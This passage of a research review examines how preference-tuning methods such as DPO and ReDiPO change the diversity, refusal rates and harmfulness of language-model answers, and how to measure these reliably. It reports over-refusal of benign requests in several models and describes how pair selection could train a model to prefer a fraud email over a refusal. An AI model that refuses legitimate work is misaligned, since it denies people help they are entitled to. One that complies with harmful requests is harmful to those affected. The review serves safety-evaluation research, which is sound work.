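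| Version | Qwen3-4B: distinct | Qwen3-4B: harmful | OLMo-3-7B: distinct | OLMo-3-7B: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: distinct | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 41.3% | 8.17 | 55.4% | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| Original assistant | 2.56 | 4.2% | 5.57 | 10.4% | 5.16 | 22.5% |
| DPO | 2.56 | 6.3% | 5.17 | 9.2% | 3.67 | 36.7% |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.0% | 5.23 | 9.2% | 4.97 | 25.0% |
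| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 2.9% | 7.43 | 8.3% | 7.42 | 19.2% |
| DDPO, story prompts | 6.83 | 29.6% | – | – | – | – |
| ReDiPO, story prompts | 5.88 | 7.5% | – | – | – | – |

On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.16 to 3.67 and raised the share of harmful answers from 22.5% to 36.7%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure. When asked to name a style of combat sport, this model gave the same sentence about boxing all ten times.

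Among the four assistant versions of Llama, the more diverse a model's answers were, the less often they were harmful. The base model broke this pattern because its answers were the most diverse and the most often harmful. Qwen3-4B showed no consistent relationship either. Its DDPO and ReDiPO versions had fairly similar diversity scores but very different harm rates.

Samuel and colleagues don't establish why DPO made Llama more harmful. A possible reason is that the reward model favoured answers that did what the user asked, which could make the model less likely to refuse. But the same recipe caused no clear increase in harm in the other two models. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between runs.

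DivPO didn't increase diversity on any of the three models. The researchers used their own implementation and chose the candidates and diversity measure themselves, so the result may not show DivPO at its best.

### How ReDiPO chooses its pairs

To increase diversity without changing the DPO algorithm, Samuel and colleagues changed how they selected the pairs:

1. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the assistant.
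2. The assistant rewrote each of the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep the content.
3. A judge model removed unsafe answers, and a reward model's scores removed those that were much worse than the assistant's average. The researchers dropped a prompt if fewer than ten answers remained, or fewer than two from the base model.
4. They gave each remaining answer a marginal diversity score, D(i) = 1 − max sim(i, j), where the maximum runs over all the other answers. This is the distance to the answer's nearest neighbour.
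5. They paired answers whose reward scores differed by no more than a set amount. In each pair, the answer with the higher marginal diversity became the preferred one.
6. They kept the quarter of the pairs with the largest gaps in marginal diversity, and limited how often any one answer could appear.

Because both answers in a pair have similar rewards, the model should learn to prefer the less common of two good answers rather than the better one. Rewriting keeps it from learning the base model's rough style along with its ideas. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and judged that 93% for OLMo, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen kept the topic at least partly. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from the rewriting rather than the base model.

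The novelist's batch shows why the safety filter matters. Suppose the distance to the nearest other response is 0.05 for each refusal, 0.10 for each art dealer story, 0.50 for the story about the false medium, and 0.80 for the working fraud email. The email and a refusal then have the largest difference in this distance. If their reward scores were close enough and no filter had removed the email, the email would become the preferred answer and the refusal the rejected one. DPO would then train the model to write fraud emails instead of declining.

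Marginal diversity favours rare answers, and a well-behaved assistant rarely gives harmful ones, so the measure can favour harmful answers. It also penalises refusals that repeat each other. Even with the filter in place, the response about the false medium could be preferred to a refusal. That preference is useful for training when the request is for crime fiction, but a similar pair could teach the model to answer a request it ought to refuse.

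### Did ReDiPO make the models safer?

Samuel and colleagues report that ReDiPO reduced harmful answers on all three models. The reductions are small, and the confidence intervals overlap every time:

| Model | Original assistant | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.2% ± 2.5 | 2.9% ± 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10.4% ± 3.7 | 8.3% ± 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% ± 5.2 | 19.2% ± 5.0 |

Each published harm rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 240. On that basis, the reductions are three, five and eight requests.

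Both versions of a model answered the same requests, so a paired comparison is more sensitive and can detect an improvement even when the intervals overlap. On Llama, ReDiPO produced harmful answers to seven requests that the original model had handled safely. The total number of harmful answers fell by eight, so 15 others must have changed from harmful to safe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time. With ordinary DPO, 40 answers became harmful and six became safe. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a million times.

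In these results, therefore, DPO clearly increased harm on Llama, and ReDiPO did not clearly change it. With the story prompts, ReDiPO's harm rate on Qwen3-4B was higher than the original model's, but again the difference was not clear. It is fair to say that ReDiPO preserved safety in these results, but not that it improved it.

It is also unclear which part of ReDiPO protected safety. In tests on OLMo, the researchers left out one component at a time:

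| Version of ReDiPO | Distinct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.43 | 8.3% |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 9.2% |
| No limit on reward differences | 7.18 | 9.6% |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 10.0% |
| Random choice of pairs | 5.76 | 10.4% |

Choosing pairs at random instead of by marginal diversity removed nearly all of the diversity gain. The researchers credit the quality filter and the reward limit with helping to preserve safety, but the harm rates without them differ from the complete method's by only two or three requests in 240. They didn't test a version without the safety filter, the component most likely to affect the harm rate.

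ReDiPO's effects on quality were mixed but mostly small. On the instruction-following test IFEval, Llama's score fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, while Qwen's stayed about the same and OLMo's rose by two points.

### Does restoring diversity have to cost safety?

DDPO is the best evidence that diversity can look healthy while harm goes unmeasured, because it increased harmful answers from Qwen3-4B about sevenfold. The model also lost much of its ability as an assistant. Its IFEval score fell from 81.7% to 56.6%. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of 10, it fell from the original assistant's 7.5 to 5.3, close to the base model's 5.5. This looks like a partial return to the base model, which gives diverse answers but also answers harmful requests.

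The comparison doesn't show that DDPO's way of weighting pairs caused the harm. The DDPO model learned from human-written stories, while ReDiPO used filtered, model-written answers to the same prompts. Training DDPO on ReDiPO's filtered answers would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the data.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a cost. Slocum and colleagues proposed Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which splits the KL penalty of RLHF into two parts with separate strengths. Training then maximises

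average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers and H(π, π_ref) is their cross-entropy with the reference model, a measure of how unlikely the reference model finds them. When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. A larger α rewards variety without strengthening the pull towards the reference model. The ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π_DPO(y)^(β/α),

where π_DPO is the optimum of ordinary RLHF or DPO with the same β. SPL therefore flattens the probabilities of whole answers, with α/β as the temperature.

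Flattening raises the probability of rare answers whether or not they are harmful. Suppose an ideal DPO model has two possible answers to a request, a refusal and a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million. At α/β = 2, the ratio of their probabilities becomes its square root, so the harmful answer appears about once in 1,000 attempts. Real models have many possible answers, so the increase could be larger or smaller, but the example shows how a safe-looking model could become much riskier without any change in its preferences.

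Whether SPL does this in practice is an open question. Slocum and colleagues trained with it on HH-RLHF, which contains preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested values of α/β from 1 to 11. Their main results compare diversity with several measures of quality, and SPL gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature on all nine combinations. One quality measure was a reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have penalised harmful answers. But like an average distance, an average reward would barely change if one answer in 1,000 became dangerous.

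*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits each answer into two steps. The model first writes an intent, which is a few keywords or a short summary, at a high temperature to vary the idea. It then writes the full answer at a lower temperature to keep the text coherent. In the paper's tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, combining this method with DPO produced answers with higher reward than DPO alone at any given level of diversity.

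They also scored the answers on 15 undesirable traits with Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments. The new method did as well as or better than DPO on nine traits and worse on six, yet the paper says in one place that the method doesn't make undesirable traits more likely. Some of the traits, such as spam and incoherence, have little to do with danger.

A low toxicity score doesn't show that a model is safe, because polite instructions for a crime don't count as toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) treats toxicity and compliance separately, and reports that a Llama model complied with more unsafe requests after fine-tuning while its average toxicity changed little.

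The experiments don't support the claim that restoring diversity must make a model less safe. ReDiPO more than doubled the number of distinct answers from Qwen3-4B and raised it by a third or more on the other two models, without a detectable increase in harm. The temperature experiment on LLaMA-7B supports the same conclusion for four of its five models.

But the evidence can't rule out a small increase in harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the results are consistent with an increase of about four percentage points. Samuel and colleagues tested only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, used LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights), and sent only plainly worded harmful requests. A rise in a rare harm from one answer in a million to one in 1,000 would probably not have shown up in 240 requests.

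Methods that make all unlikely answers more probable seem riskier than methods that first remove unsafe answers. This is a reasonable inference from the mathematics and the contrast between DDPO and ReDiPO, but testing it directly would require running the same method with and without a safety filter and measuring harm both times.

### Which studies measured all three?

The table shows which figures appear in the main results of five studies that trained models and measured the variety of their answers. Four used preference tuning. The fifth, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is the earlier experiment on resistance to jailbreaks. A dash means the main results don't include that figure.

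| Study | Diversity | Refusal of harmless requests | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | Embedding distance, NLI and EAD, on harmless prompts | Yes | Share of harmful requests answered harmfully |
| Samuel and colleagues | Distinct answers, on open-ended prompts | – | Share of harmful requests answered harmfully |
| *Intent Factored Generation* | Entropy across groups of similar answers | – | Toxicity and other undesirable traits |
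| Slocum and colleagues | Embedding distance, disagreement and variety of content | – | – |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Different answers among 100,000, on harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers judged harmful |

These studies are not a representative sample, so the table can't show how common the gaps are in research on tuning, but the gaps do affect how to read individual results. For instance, ReDiPO's low harm rate could in principle come from a model that refuses too readily. Its high diversity on open-ended prompts makes widespread refusal unlikely, because repeated refusals would usually count as one kind of answer. But its prompts don't test whether the more varied model is more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the novelist's request for a convincing con artist.

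## Which measures should a tuning experiment report together?

Every measure described so far misses something that another measure usually captures. The table lists a minimum set of measures for comparing checkpoints of a model before and after tuning. The set is based on the combined findings on diversity, refusal and harm, and is not an established standard.

| Measure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
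| A diversity score for wording, such as EAD | Missing a fixed template or repeated phrases |
| A diversity score for meaning, such as mean pairwise distance | Counting paraphrases as new ideas |
| Quality or validity of the answers | Treating the removal of bad answers as a loss, or nonsense as a gain |
| Refusal rates on ordinary harmless, borderline and harmful prompts | Mistaking indiscriminate refusal for safety |
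| Diversity among non-refused answers, next to the pooled score | Counting refusals as variety |
| Harm rate | Assuming that a model with varied answers is safe |
| Distribution of per-prompt risk | Overlooking a prompt that often produces harm |
| At-least-once risk for a stated number of answers | Dismissing rare harm when users can try again |

The pooled score covers every answer, including refusals. Tuning experiments should report a separate refusal rate for borderline prompts, which are harmless but look dangerous, because models seldom refuse ordinary questions. If a test has 950 ordinary prompts and 50 borderline ones, a model that refuses half of the borderline prompts and nothing else has an overall over-refusal rate of only 2.5%.

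Existing studies combine parts of this set. Karouzos and colleagues measured wording, meaning and quality on the same models. Janiak and colleagues measured wording, meaning, over-refusal and harm, while Samuel and colleagues measured diversity, quality and harm. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of each request separately, which covers the last two rows, but they didn't measure diversity. None of these studies reports both a pooled diversity score and one without refusals in its main results.

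### Two checkpoints compared

Suppose a team sends two checkpoints of a model 100 ordinary questions, 100 requests for crime fiction and 100 harmful requests, and samples 16 answers to each prompt. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the diversity and quality scores are for the crime fiction.

| Measure | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | What a reader would miss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
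| Wording, non-refused answers (EAD) | 0.70 | 0.76 | The stories use more varied words |
| Meaning, all answers | 0.20 | 0.41 | How much refusals distort the score |
| Meaning, non-refused answers | 0.20 | 0.16 | The stories themselves became more alike |
| Stories that pass a quality test | 80% | 95% | Some of the lost variety may have been bad writing |
| Refusals, ordinary questions | 0% | 0% | The new refusals don't extend to ordinary questions |
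| Refusals, crime fiction | 0% | 25% | A quarter of attempts produce no story |
| Refusals, harmful requests | 90% | 98% | The model became more cautious on average |
| Harm rate, harmful requests | 0.5% | 0.5% | The extra caution didn't reduce harm |
| Highest observed risk for one request | 6% | 50% | One request produces harm half the time |
| Harmful requests with at least one harmful answer in 16 | 8% | 1% | The first checkpoint's harm is spread over more requests |

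The second checkpoint gives refusals for four of its 16 answers to every fiction prompt. With the distances used in the earlier refusal example, those four refusals account for the whole rise in the pooled score. If the team published only that score and the harm rate, a reader would conclude that tuning had doubled diversity without making the model less safe.

Both checkpoints gave eight harmful answers out of 1,600. The first gave one to each of eight requests, and the second gave all eight to a single request. Someone who sends that request to the second checkpoint needs two attempts on average to get a harmful answer. This 50% estimate is rough because it comes from only 16 samples, and the true risk could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The first checkpoint's estimate of 6% for each of its eight requests is even less certain. If all 100 requests had a true risk of 0.5%, we would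 expect about eight of them to produce a harmful answer in a test of this size.

The last row would favour the second checkpoint if the team published it without the row above. It also depends on the number of answers. If h of the K answers to a prompt are harmful, the chance that n of those answers, drawn at random, include a harmful one is

1 − C(K − h, n) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaged over the 100 requests, this gives 0.5% for both checkpoints at n = 1. At n = 4 it gives 2% for the first and just under 1% for the second, and at n = 16 it gives the 8% and 1% in the table.

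When n is greater than K, researchers have to extrapolate from the estimated risk. Joshi and colleagues describe a prompt with a safe greedy answer and three harmful answers among 16 samples. They use the estimated risk of 19% to calculate a chance of more than 95% that a batch of 16 contains at least one harmful answer. But three harmful answers in 16 are consistent with a true risk between about 4% and 46%, so the chance for a new batch could be as low as 48%. A report should therefore give both n and the number of samples used to estimate an at-least-once figure.

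### The same conditions for every checkpoint

The team should use the same prompts, temperature, system prompt and number of samples for every checkpoint. One of those checkpoints should be the model immediately before preference tuning, because a comparison with the base model would also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. If only the tuned checkpoint had such instructions, it could look safer even if tuning had changed nothing.

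Temperature also affects how consistently a model responds to harmful prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each. A judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Across all temperatures and seeds, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. With temperature fixed and only the seed varied, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

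Labels varied even at temperature 0 because greedy decoding wasn't exactly repeatable on Larsen's hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text with all five seeds for 73% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The judge also added some variation.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the most common label among three samples matched the most common label among all 20 for 95% of prompts. This rule works for finding what a model usually does, but it can miss harm, because a prompt that draws 12 refusals and 8 harmful answers is still labeled a refusal.

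His data also support publishing the distribution of risk. Only 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs produced any full compliance in 20 answers. For the median pair among those 454, a user could expect compliance within two attempts. Much of the risk was therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, as at the second checkpoint. Copyright requests were especially unstable, so some of this compliance is less dangerous than the label "harmful" suggests.

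### Several training runs

Each training run has a random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, tested how much the seed changes a safety score. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, without any safety examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints.

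They sent each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The harmfulness score was the share of requests the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised it substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly scored between 0.73 and 0.82 at temperature 0.7, depending on the training seed. Random variation in the sampled answers also contributed to that gap.

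For five runs, a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. If two tuning methods each varied that much between runs, the difference between a single run of each would have a standard error of about 0.055. An improvement of 0.05 would therefore be weak evidence that one method was safer. With five runs of each, the standard error would fall to about 0.025.

Fraser and colleagues found that Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. The same checkpoint also gave different scores when they repeated the test at 0.7, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals.

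These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much preference tuning varies between seeds, but they are reason enough not to assume the variation is small.

### Confidence intervals that resample prompts

Sixteen answers to one prompt say a lot about that prompt and little about others. For P prompts with K answers each, the variance of the measured harm rate is

[Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p) / K] / P,

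where p is the per-prompt risk. Extra answers to each prompt reduce only the second term in the brackets, while extra prompts reduce the whole expression. Suppose 1% of prompts have a risk of 50% and the rest have none. Doubling the answers per prompt from 16 to 32 would cut the standard error by less than 2%, but doubling the number of prompts would cut it by 29%.

A bootstrap can take this into account. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used this method with 100 prompts and 100 answers to each.

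Drawing single answers instead can make the interval far too narrow. For the two illustrative checkpoints, the intervals for the harm rate are:

| What the bootstrap resamples | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.2% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Prompts, with all their answers | 0.2% to 0.9% | 0% to 1.5% |

Even the wider interval is only approximate when one prompt accounts for all the harm. It includes zero, although harmful answers occurred, because 37% of the resamples leave out that prompt. Finding one such prompt in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to 5.4%, which would put the harm rate at about 2.7%. If a checkpoint gives no harmful answers, the bootstrap interval has no width, and researchers should use the upper bounds for clean tests instead.

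Correcting for related items widens error bars more in some datasets than in others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, found that standard errors could more than triple when the calculation accounted for groups of related questions. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research proposals written by models, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

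The bootstrap should also use the same resampled prompts for every checkpoint, as *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) did for all its models and temperatures, so that the comparison stays paired. For diversity, the 120 pairs in a batch of 16 answers aren't independent because they reuse the same answers, so the simplest approach is to calculate one score per prompt and resample those scores.

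None of this covers variation between training runs. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) separates the variation expected with new questions from the variation when the same model answers again. A new training run adds a third kind. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) notes that its intervals, which are computed by resampling questions, leave out variation between runs of the test. A tuning study with only three to five training runs can publish the result of each.

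### Separate budgets for diversity and rare harm

A few hundred harmless prompts with 16 answers each are enough for a useful diversity estimate. The same number of answers can't measure a one-in-10,000 risk, and 10,000 answers to each story prompt would mostly waste money. Measuring rare harm therefore requires separate prompts and a separate budget.

Importance sampling can reduce that budget. To build the proposal model, Angell and colleagues averaged the tested model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples and calculated the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful answers more likely. They kept the steered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on 10% of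 the requests and then drew 1,000 answers per request.

A tuning experiment could perhaps reuse those answers across checkpoints. A team would generate and judge the answers once, then recalculate each answer's weight for each checkpoint using its probability under that checkpoint. This would fail if tuning introduced harmful answers that the proposal model rarely gives. Angell and colleagues built a separate proposal for each model, so their results don't show how well sharing one would work.

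### What laboratories publish

A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports harm and refusal together. The model rarely refused benign requests, but its rate of harmless responses was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. When it worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often of the models compared and refused malicious requests least often.

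Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports results from cyber-related tests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

When harm rates are close to zero, refusal rates on benign requests may distinguish models better. According to *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the Claude Opus 4.5 model card, the model gave harmless responses to 99.78% of requests that violated Anthropic's policies. But it refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

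Averages can also hide where the failures are. *Section 8*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless rate of 97.84%, but the model failed more than 25% of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. This breakdown by subject is coarser than per-prompt risk but much more informative than the average.

OpenAI's October system card update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate chapters on safe completions, challenging prompts and jailbreaks. After finding that the GPT-6.2 models, released in November, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted the boundaries of what they refuse, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. After such a change, the refusal rate on borderline prompts would show whether the models had begun to refuse more legitimate requests.

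None of the results above measures how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. A tuning experiment could publish diversity scores both with and without refusals. The closest precedent comes from outside testers of Claude Fable 5. When that model refused a task, the system could pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the model refused about 35% of tasks, and the evaluators made a separate comparison using only tasks without a substitution.

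### Cost, judges and too many numbers

Cost is a serious objection to repeated training. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, one run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated the training with different seeds only on Alpaca. Runs on large models can cost far more. But they argue that claims that one model is safer than another need some estimate of uncertainty, and they ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than one run each of five models.

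Sampling takes fewer resources. A thorough design might use 500 ordinary prompts, 250 borderline ones and 300 harmful ones, with 16 answers to each. That makes 16,800 answers per checkpoint, or about 100,000 for five training runs and the model before tuning. Fraser and colleagues generated roughly 190,000 answers for their study. The separate budget for rare harm would add to this total.

A second objection is that the results depend on the judge. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89% of them, but one labelled 5.6% as full compliance and the other 8.3%, about one and a half times as many. Overall agreement was high mainly because both judges recognised most refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they sampled each request 100 times.

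Using one judge for every checkpoint removes differences between judges, but it doesn't help if the judge makes more errors on one checkpoint than another. Researchers should check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each checkpoint by hand. If a second judge reverses the order of two checkpoints, the study shouldn't claim that either is safer. The judge should also run at temperature 0. Larsen ran one of his judges at its default temperature, and it gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers.

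The third objection is that reporting ten or so numbers makes it easier to emphasize only the favorable ones. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which two or three comparisons their conclusion depends on. Combining all the measures into one score would shorten the table, but more refusals could then offset a dangerous prompt.

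A cheaper version could keep every measure and reduce the number of answers. The designs here are suggestions based on the calculations above:

| Part of the test | Thorough version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 500 × 16 answers | 100 × 4 answers |
| Borderline prompts | 250 × 16 answers | 100 × 4 answers |
| Harmful prompts | 300 × 16 answers | 200 × 4 answers |
| Follow-up on harm | Importance sampling for rare harm | 50 more answers to each prompt with a flagged answer |
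| Training runs | 5 | 3, or 1 with a clear warning |

The smaller version needs 1,600 answers per checkpoint before any follow-up. Mean pairwise distance suits it better than a count of distinct answers, because the count depends on batch size. The team should estimate the risk for each flagged prompt from the follow-up answers alone, since it chose those prompts because one of the original four answers looked harmful.

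Testing more prompts with fewer answers each can make rare harms easier to find. Suppose again that 1% of possible prompts have a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none. A test of 100 prompts with 16 answers each has a 37% chance of finding no harm, because it may not include any of the dangerous prompts. With 200 prompts and four answers each, that chance falls to 15%, even though the test uses half as many answers in total.

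But after four harmless answers to a prompt, the chance of a harmful answer to it could still be as high as 53%. Using a single greedy answer instead would save more money but miss more harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful on prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. The paper calls this a low risk, but if the risk were 1.4% on every such prompt, one in five batches of 16 answers would contain a harmful one.
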